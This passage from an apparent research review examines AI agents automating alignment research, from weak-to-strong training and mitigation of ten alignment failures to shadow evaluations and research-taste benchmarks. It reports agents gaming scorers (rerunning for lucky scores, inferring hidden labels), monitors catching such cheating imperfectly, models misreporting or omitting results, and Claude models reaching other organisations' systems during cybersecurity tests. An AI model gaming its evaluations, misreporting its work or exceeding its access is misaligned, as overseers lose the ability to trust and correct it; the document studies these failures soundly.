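Cunningham and Shetty also expect the gains from cheap trials to run out. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. Agents pick faster than people but can reach only the lower apples, while people can reach them all. If agents can reach 60 per cent of the apples, adding more agents won't get the other 40 per cent. The best plan is to spend on agents first and switch to people once the low apples are nearly gone. People will then have to spend hours choosing carefully what to try, as they did before.

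The evidence they had gathered by April 2026 was consistent with this. In a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, one human invention, an optimiser called Muon, had cut training time by 21 per cent, while two contributions from AI systems had each saved about 1 per cent. In their model, each new generation of agents can find improvements that earlier ones could not, so these examples are weak evidence of how much is beyond agents now.

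The most far-reaching reply is to delegate direction as well. If agents choose the problems and design the experiments, f rises again. In the 100-hour project, handing over the eight hours of direction raises the gain from 4.6 to about 7.3. But worse choices of experiment would lower p. If the share of sound results fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the team would finish projects faster but produce fewer sound results per week than before. The break-even point is about 13 per cent, so the agents' direction could be noticeably worse than a person's and still be worth having, provided that reviewers could keep up with the extra flawed work.

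Anthropic's test on researchers' detours gives some evidence of how good that direction is. At 129 such moments, a Claude judge that could see how the session turned out preferred Mythos Preview's suggested next step to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

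On these figures, a researcher who delegated every such decision would benefit only if more than about two thirds of her own choices were detours. Delegating only the decisions she was about to get wrong would work much better, but she would have to recognise them in advance, whereas Anthropic identified them in hindsight, from how the sessions went.

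## What is left for people when a result can be scored automatically?

Automatic scoring removes much of the checking from research, because a program can rank hundreds of results that nobody has time to read. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic ran two experiments in which agents worked on alignment problems that could be scored this way. In both, the agents found better methods than people had. The people spent their effort choosing what to measure, stopping the agents from cheating and working out what a high score meant.

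### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues published the first experiment, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in April 2026. It used the problem in which a weak model stands in for people and a strong model stands in for a future system smarter than people.

The weak model, or teacher, labels a set of examples and gets some wrong. In the main task, each example is a pair of chatbot replies, and the label is a guess at which one people prefer. Researchers then train the strong model, or student, on these labels. A student that copies its teacher perfectly will copy the mistakes too. But the student is larger and may already be fairly good at telling which reply is better. The aim is to find a training method that uses this ability to make the student more accurate than its teacher.

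To find out how good the student could be, researchers also train a copy of it on correct labels. The score, called performance gap recovered or PGR, is the share of the distance from the teacher to this ceiling that the student covers. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives a formula equivalent to this:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that is right 70 per cent of the time has recovered 10 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the bad labels did no harm.

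Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel for five days. Each agent ran its own experiments, sent its predictions to a server that returned a PGR, and shared findings and code with the others. After 800 cumulative hours, their best method had a PGR of 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. With the accuracies in the example, the authors would have raised the student from 60 to 64.6 per cent, and the agents to 79.4 per cent.

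The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The human researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they were gradually tuning their methods to the test. Their score of 0.97 is therefore probably too high.

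Even so, the agents had found methods that worked. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the way the student already grouped similar examples. The authors had expected many of the successful directions to fail.

The team then applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, adjusting settings but not changing the methods themselves. In these tasks, the student judges whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. According to Anthropic, the best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance in coding. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

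A test closer to real use was less successful. Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, within the noise. They suspect that the one simple way they tried of asking the model for its own preferences was too crude. One unsuccessful trial of one method is weak evidence that such methods cannot work on large models. But the PGR did not predict the failure, and people had to run the production test to discover it.

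### What the people did

The agents proposed the ideas, wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the results. The authors chose the problem, built the score, gave each agent a starting direction and looked for cheating.

The experiment depended on the researchers' choice of problem, which Anthropic describes as unusually well suited to automation because it has a single objective measure of success. Building the score took more care. The researchers needed two models far enough apart in performance to leave a gap worth closing, but small enough that a training run took less than two hours. They checked that the student could not remember the answers from its earlier training, and they removed the correct labels from the agents' environments. In the coding task, they balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty so that a model could not guess whether a solution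 was right from the difficulty alone.

The agents still found ways to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it had the student pick that answer and ignore the teacher. In coding, the researchers had collected solutions from several AI models so that one model's writing style would not distort the results. This created a new shortcut, because agents learned to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and some groups were right more often than others.

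Other agents ran the code they were supposed to judge and saw whether it worked. Some exploited the scoring server by repeating a run with different random settings and keeping the luckiest result, or by making small changes to their answers and inferring the correct labels from how the score changed.

The team had predicted none of these hacks, and when it patched the environment, agents found new ones. Limiting submissions stopped the abuse of the server only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours. With looser limits, they rationed their submissions and used the same tricks. The team disqualified the entries it caught.

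A person has to understand the experiment's purpose to see why some of these tricks count as cheating. For example, an agent that runs a piece of code labels it correctly, so its score is accurate. But running the code is useless here because the experiment represents a future in which people cannot check the answers so easily.

A second test set can also miss such shortcuts. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on harder problems set aside for testing, presumably because the same patterns appeared in both sets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

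AI monitors can take over some of the search for cheating. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), at Meta and several universities, tested how well monitors detect it. They collected 169 records of agents cheating on research tasks, including a version of Wen and colleagues' problem. The agents cheated of their own accord in 41 of the records, and the researchers planted the cheating in the other 128. A typical record contained 264 commands, only one of which was part of the cheating.

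The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed commands and false alarms. But the monitors had to identify the exact commands. The same monitor could probably be more useful to a supervisor who only wants to know which records to read.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment covered the ten alignment failures mentioned earlier, including sycophancy and deception. Chen and colleagues published it in August 2026, claiming in the title that automated researchers could "reliably mitigate" such failures. A later version has the more cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026).

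For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a better way to train a small open model. Each attempt took about half an hour on one processor. The agents wrote a short paper about each method before trying it, and an AI monitor checked the code before it ran. They submitted trained models instead of answers and never saw the test questions, which prevented several of the hacks from the first experiment.

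The team scored each method on three to five public benchmarks for the same failure and combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and 5 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 55 per cent but the geometric mean is 32 per cent. If one benchmark does not improve, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent gains little by concentrating on the easy ones. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

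Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Most of the gains also appeared in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Cheating was rarer than one might expect from the first experiment. An AI monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Only one of these attempts reached the top three for its failure. But the monitor was the same model as the agents, and the team thinks an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage.

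### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and supplied 30, covering seven of the ten failures. The team then turned each idea into code and trained the model with it.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it, but that average includes three failures on which no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents averaged 8.6 hours.

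The researchers, however, had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try a method, find out what went wrong and try again, about 150 times per failure. The team therefore does not consider the comparison direct. It also notes that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas with more time and stronger incentives.

The best of 150 scores is also partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high. These numbers are illustrative, but the bias always favours whoever has more attempts.

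The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human ideas they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 per cent. These figures compare the best of many agent attempts with a typical human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20 per cent better than the best human idea. Both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. Much of the agents' advantage on this task may have come from their ability to refine that approach.

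People do better than agents when they can refine their ideas too. The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents a version of the public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The starting point was 3,290 training steps, and people had brought the record down to 2,600. In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reported 153 runs with 18 models. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the human record. The agents had no internet access, and Prime Intellect found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The contest measures efficient training rather than alignment, but it has the same kind of automatic score.

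Someone also has to confirm that a small improvement is real. The Decoder reports that in a similar test by METR, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 per cent of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, though many were unoriginal. METR (2026) warns that published accounts of AI contributions to such problems are biased towards successes.

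In the part of the study closest to Anthropic's own work, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of the ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent.

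Anthropic calls the agent's solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. But the agent was optimising for these ten failures and this type of audit, while normal training has to cover much more. The team also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks. The result is stronger evidence that agents can produce useful alignment data efficiently than that they could replace the full procedure.

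### How much direction helps

The two experiments seem to disagree about whether agents need people to point them in the right direction.

In the first, each of the nine agents had a different, deliberately vague starting point. For example, one was to use tools for examining a model's internal workings, and another was to think about giving some training examples more weight than others. For comparison, nine agents ran without assigned directions. They soon settled on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Their PGR was a little under 0.69, almost three times the human PGR, compared with 0.97 for the agents with directions.

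*Beneath the Diff* (2026) reports a similar loss of diversity, which it calls "algorithmic mode collapse", in agents that repeatedly edit code. The agents settle on a narrow set of edits that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. Agents in the first group had to implement the idea faithfully before changing it, but could abandon it after a fair try. The two groups performed about equally well. Both had read a survey of published research, so the result means that one more idea from an expert added little to what they had read, not that agents could manage without human ideas.

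The researchers also tested variety directly, on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests. Some teams of five agents received five different human ideas, some shared one idea and some had none. Diversity was measured on a scale from 0 bits, when all recent methods belonged to one family, to 3 bits, when they were spread evenly over eight. Teams with five ideas began at 1.9 bits and teams with one at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and all the teams ended near 0.4 bits. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but within the margin of error.

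| Guidance | Experiment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A different vague direction for each agent | Wen and colleagues | PGR of 0.97, against just under 0.69 without directions |
| A fixed sequence of steps to follow | Wen and colleagues, early trials | Worse than letting agents plan their own work |
| Many specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance | Wen and colleagues, early trials | Much worse than vague directions |
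| One specific expert idea for the whole team | Chen and colleagues | About the same as no idea |
| Five specific expert ideas, one per agent | Chen and colleagues | About the same as no idea |

These findings may be compatible because a vague direction leads the agents to try different approaches and lets each one adapt to what it finds, while a specific idea is a single guess that an agent with a reliable score can quickly test. In Wen and colleagues' early trials, many ideas that sounded sensible failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them wasted computing power.

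The problems also differed in how much exploration they needed. Published methods for raising PGR had reached only 0.23, so agents that all followed familiar approaches could miss large improvements. For many of the ten alignment failures, the literature already contained a good starting point. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used the same published technique. The agents' ideas became slightly less varied over time while their scores kept rising.

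These explanations are plausible but untested. The experiments used different models and problems, and the first compared only one team that had directions with one that didn't. Nobody has tried varied, vague directions on the ten alignment failures.

A supervisor may be able to decide the question on time and money alone. Writing nine vague directions takes a few minutes. An expert's idea took up to eight hours and cost up to $1,200, at $150 an hour, but did not improve the result. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees. When a task has a good automatic score, experts probably have better uses for their time than proposing methods.

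### Designing the evaluation

Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Anthropic's summary makes the weaker claim that evaluation "could become" the core bottleneck.

Chen and colleagues' results give this conclusion considerable support. In one trial, agents tried to protect a model against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that the model is processing. The agents saw their score on only one benchmark, where their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap. On two other benchmarks for the same failure, it closed 2 per cent and minus 12 per cent, the negative figure meaning that the model had become worse. The researchers repeated the trial with jailbreaks, using three teams and a different benchmark for each, and again almost none of the improvement carried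 over.

The team's choice of what else to measure mattered just as much. In a week-long run on a larger model, agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring method scored 48, more than twice the 21.6 of the best method the team accepted. It was better on nine of the ten behaviours, but it also made the model refuse harmless requests more often. The team had foreseen this problem and was measuring such refusals; without that measurement, the method would have won despite making the model less useful.

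A check can also be too loose. In the main experiment, the winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score on all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them. These drops passed the check because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A company would need a stricter test before using one of these methods.

Further searching seems to add little once agents have a fairly good method. On a Petri scale where 10 is the worst behaviour, the untrained model scored 7.5 for deception, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the top-ranked method scored 5.7. The results for prompt injection were similar. The researchers looked at only four methods for each of these two failures, and they suggest several possible causes for the pattern, including the limits of small models. If the pattern holds, better tests would help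 more than better-optimised methods.

Neither experiment measured how much human time evaluation takes, so the claim about a bottleneck is a judgement, not a finding. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the model had understood the task. This is manageable, but other researchers had already built most of the benchmarks. Creating one for a new failure would take much longer.

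Agents may learn to do that work as well. Li and colleagues had Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 create benchmarks for research agents and improve them over ten rounds. The aim was a valid benchmark that was difficult for current models. After each round, Muse Spark received the results of a copy of itself and a weaker model on the tasks, along with an AI reviewer's criticisms.

Without human help, the agent produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100, which left almost nothing to improve. The researchers then asked for a benchmark on whether reviewers' criticisms of a paper had been answered. When a person described the aim in one sentence, Opus 5 scored 83. When a person wrote detailed instructions and selected the source material, it scored 66. For a benchmark on avoiding research ideas that had already failed, the corresponding scores were 91 and 84.

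People also helped when the agent got stuck. Halfway through its work on a third benchmark, which tests finding hidden bugs in training code, a person gave it three concrete instructions on how to build the tasks. Muse Spark itself scored 64 on the resulting benchmark, compared with 88 when the agent continued alone.

The study was small. The agent made only one benchmark without help, and each benchmark had ten tasks. The design also cannot separate the effect of the instructions from that of the source material. AI judges checked whether the benchmarks were valid, which matters because a hard benchmark can still measure the wrong thing. Li and colleagues also expect agents to need less help as they improve.

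Still, detailed human direction was valuable here, though it made no difference to Chen and colleagues' agents. This may be because their agents had a trustworthy score and could learn by trial and error whatever an expert might have told them. An agent that is building the score has less to learn from. It can find out whether a test is difficult, but it needs somebody to decide whether the test measures anything that matters.

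People must also know about a failure before they can build a test for it. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found that its pre-release testing had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of being real or simulated. It has since added one, but it considers how to design tests that represent a model's behaviour in real use an open research problem.

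An agent improving Claude's scores on the earlier tests would have had no reason to fix this behaviour. Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast new or rare failures, and building tools that turn a few examples of a failure into a full evaluation. These tools would make tests easier to build, but people would still have to decide which failures were serious enough to test for.

Evaluation also includes understanding why a method works. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing them. They do not expect this to last if agents learn only to maximise a score, because the agents may find methods that work but that people cannot understand.

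## What happens when agents take on questions that have no score?

When no program can score a result, somebody has to read the research and judge whether it is good. Scientists usually do this through peer review, in which other researchers assess a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. An AI-written paper first passed such a review in 2025. The company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its system AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that Sakana's researchers had helped choose the questions by picking three promising ideas from 40 that the system generated.

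Workshops are usually easier to get into than the main conference, and peer review is unreliable even at the main conference. NeurIPS, another leading conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite these results and add that a developer can submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted. They propose a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation.

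### Two shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. The paper's authors then grade the agent's answer as they would review a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The first, from a team that includes researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, is about a model's persona, its stable habits of behaviour. The agent had to find out whether people can break a persona down into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The second, from a team that includes researchers at the University of Toronto, is about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models lose accuracy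 without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that works without using the correct answers and goes off when accuracy really falls.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question. It had five days, $3,000 to spend on model use, separate credit for running experiments, and access to the web. During the runs, people intervened to repair the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline to six days, and to ask for more readable papers.

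The authors rejected both papers and were confident in their verdicts.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables of data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |

David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, saw no principled reason for the agent's choice of five traits, which included cheerfulness and formality. Africa also doubted how the agent measured them. The agent trained the model on text typical of a trait and then counted words typical of that trait, so a high score might only mean that the model had picked up the vocabulary. In a fair comparison, adjusting the weights worked no better than an existing method, so it was unclear what the new approach was for.

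On the second question, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well as an alarm, and concluded that no internal signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the two reviewers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both reviewers also found the writing very hard to follow.

They were more positive about the early stages. The agents' literature reviews impressed them, and the first hypotheses resembled their own. The agents also ran hundreds of experiments and solved all but one of the technical problems they met. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 12 collaborators, whose median estimate of the chance of acceptance was 30 per cent. Most expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not fix, but this did not happen.

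### Where the agents went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues identified five failure modes from the agents' logs. One was poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. Both agents relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets that could not settle the question. The agent working on the alarm used real tables but altered them to imitate changing conditions. It used data that had changed naturally only for a few final checks.

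The agents also responded to criticism without much creativity. Each had an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the experts later made, including the one about hand-picked traits. But it listed them among many minor complaints, and the agents gave all the complaints similar weight. They added caveats and made smaller claims, although they needed to redesign the experiments.

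Neither agent started over when its approach failed. The alarm agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 100-plus hours on a paper about why such alarms do not work. It could have started fresh copies of itself with no knowledge of the failed attempts, as it routinely did for other jobs.

The agents' poor awareness of time and money made this worse. They used only $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned from text written by people, who work far more slowly.

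The fifth failure was instruction drift, in which an agent gradually stops following its instructions. The persona agent set aside 42 hours for exploration, as the team had asked, but settled on a method after five hours. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without a review.

To check whether the fault lay with one model or its software, the team gave the alarm question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. This agent found a dataset that had changed naturally, which was a clear improvement. But it spent most of its time trying out ideas, and most of the money was gone before it began to test one at scale. The $3,000 ran out in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

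Grading a paper in this depth takes days, and the team spent over a hundred hours analysing logs, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by two team members. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues allowed for expert ideas, a hundred hours would cost $15,000, more than six times the cost of the two agents' model use. A supervisor could have skipped most of the logs if the only task was to accept or reject the papers, but not if the aim was also to improve the next run.

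### Reports that look better than the research

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the main agents in the shadow evaluations hid or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. Subagents, to which a main agent delegates work, misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

Epoch AI had a worse experience in October 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a post-training method that matched SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Unlike the shadow evaluations, this task had a score, but no one could tell from the score whether a method was new or whether it had caused the improvement.

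On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. It also slowed training, and at similar training times the figure was 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' own reports gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score, as some of Wen and colleagues' agents did, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also explained the new methods in detail without saying clearly that these methods had very little effect or came from existing work. Epoch's researchers had to check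 every result themselves.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they only had to carry out a known idea. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, abandoned it after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper. An agent can run experiments without technical trouble and still give up on a good method because its first attempts were poor, which complicates the impression from the shadow evaluations that the agents seemed to have mastered the engineering.

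A larger study shows how misleading a finished paper can be. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. An AI reviewer that read only the papers gave Claude Code's an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave human submissions to ICLR. When other AI reviewers could also see the code and logs, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85. The researchers then compared every paper with its files.

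| Agent | Paper does not match its files | False references | Too little evidence | Planned experiments missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

None of the 117 papers met the standard of a top conference. The fall in scores may partly reflect stricter reviewers, since the reviewers with access to the files were different AI systems. The first reviewer was also a poor judge of human work, scoring accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points above rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points among human reviewers. The comparison with the files is stronger evidence, because whether a number in a paper matches the logs is a factual question.

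Honest reporting did not guarantee useful research. Codex rarely misreported anything, but 41 per cent of its papers had too little evidence, often because it presented them as pilot studies. A supervisor who checked only that the numbers were real would have passed nearly all of them.

### What a supervisor has to catch

Both shadow evaluations started with good questions, which the agents then weakened. One agent had to build an alarm and ended up arguing that nobody could build it as requested. Africa observed that the other agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as it discarded them. A weak question is cheapest to correct before anyone has spent money on it, but approving a research plan on the first day is not enough. Somebody also has to notice when an agent quietly swaps its question for an easier one.

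An experiment is uninformative if no result would settle the question. Trehan and Chopra encountered this problem when they used a chain of AI agents to attempt four machine learning research projects. The agents tested a hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method used for comparison, was performing 95 per cent below its established level, so beating it would have proved nothing. The code still runs and produces a number in such cases, so a supervisor will miss the problem unless she knows roughly what the baseline should score.

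Unsupported conclusions can be harder to spot, because every number in a report may be correct. In another of the four projects, the agents were supposed to combine two existing methods for planning ahead. Training took too long, so the coding agent switched to a simpler method that left out the main idea. If the project had led to a paper, its results could have been accurate but unrelated to the hypothesis. A supervisor has to compare the code with the plan to catch this.

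An agent's failure to change course becomes visible only over time. After 14 hours, the alarm agent had abandoned six ideas and left most of its budget unspent. Anyone checking on it then could have sent it back to the strongest idea with better data. The reviewers saw only the finished paper, when it was too late to intervene. Trehan and Chopra watched their projects as they ran. Their system included an agent for deciding what to do after a failure, but in most cases people ended the failing experiments themselves.

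Three of their four projects failed. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required each paper's first author to be an AI system and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Even in that project, the agents did not flag faulty output until a person intervened.

Self-checking is currently one of agents' weak points, though they might eventually catch such problems themselves. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sorts agents' failures on 100 research tasks into 45 patterns. One pattern from the self-checking stage appeared in 82.5 per cent of the analyses. An AI judge did most of the sorting, although its developers compared its labels with human experts' labels on 50 runs.

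### Small samples and newer models

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents succeed at open-ended research. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would have a one in four chance of failing both times. The reviewers' reasons and the logs are more informative than the count, especially since similar failures appeared with a different model and in other studies.

The reviewers may also have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had their own answers to the questions, and they were co-authors of the study. In a side comment, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of the original one, which is the kind of objection a reviewer with another answer in mind would raise. But a reviewer's knowledge of the answer sometimes helped the agent. Nguyen confirmed from experience that the signals the agent had tried do not work, and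 objected only to the sweeping conclusion. The agents' AI reviewers had no answers of their own to defend and made many of the same criticisms. Bias could have lowered the grades, but it probably does not explain the rejections.

The study's design may also have contributed to the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had made no progress, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative result. The core team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this, and they recruited collaborators with other views. The group still disagrees about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into early beliefs.

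It is unclear whether these failures will slow AI progress in general. AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that much of the progress might come from tasks with a clear score, but doubts that such tasks alone could produce an explosion. Alignment research depends more on questions that have no clear score. One is the persona question, which matters for alignment because a model's persona can affect how likely it is to cheat or take actions that nobody approved.

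The strongest reason for caution is the age of the models. Trehan and Chopra used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, which struggled with outdated software libraries and long training runs, among other problems. A year later, Opus 4.8 handled most such technical problems, so some of the failures described here may disappear just as quickly. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that these abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

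Newer models still fall short on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November test of six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

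## Which research judgements are scarce, and can AI already make them?

Agents that worked on questions without a score ran their experiments competently but made poor choices about what to test and when to change course. They lacked research taste, which *TastyBench* (2025) was an early attempt to measure in language models. *TastyBench* separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

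Taste includes at least six skills, and AI may acquire some of them years before others. The researcher working on sycophancy needs them all.

| Skill | Example from the sycophancy project | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a vague concern into a precise question | What must a model do to count as sycophantic? | No established test |
| Choosing among problems | Does sycophancy deserve this month more than deception does? | A small test on research proposals |
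| Designing the next experiment | Which training data should the agents try next? | Several tests, including a comparison with experts |
| Reading the result | Is a two-point improvement real? | Observations from the same tests |
| Knowing when to stop | Should the agents drop a method after five failures? | Observations from the same tests |
| Deciding what a result implies for safety | How much should a better score count towards releasing the chatbot? | Indirect tests only |

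### Turning a concern into a question

Before anyone can test whether a model deceives its developers about its goals, somebody has to decide what counts as deception and how an honest model would behave differently. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) calls this step formalisation. Africa, who later reviewed the persona paper in the shadow evaluation, argues that formalisation and strategic judgement are the main bottleneck in alignment research. Three of the five research agendas on Africa's team had not yet found the right precise questions.

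One of Africa's examples is the word "persona", which could mean a state that a model keeps returning to, a hidden variable that explains its behaviour, or a cluster in its internal activity. Each definition leads to different experiments, and a person has to judge which one captures the original concern. The agent in the shadow evaluation faced a similar choice a few months later and picked five traits without a principled reason.

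Africa expects AI to make people perhaps twice as productive at this work. An agent can suggest 20 definitions for a person to choose from. But in March 2026, Africa did not expect AI to take over the choosing within 18 months. Africa called the quantitative evidence "thin" and asked readers to suggest good benchmarks for the skill.

### Choosing among problems

Researchers seldom find out whether a proposal they rejected would have worked. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore used expert opinion as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

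At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference 53 per cent of the time, close to chance. After researchers held discussions in pairs, agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68 per cent for preferences held with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals with a clear gap in scores, and they estimate that experts agree on these 77 per cent of the time.

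The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60 per cent of pairs. Nearly all the other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored within the margin of error of chance.

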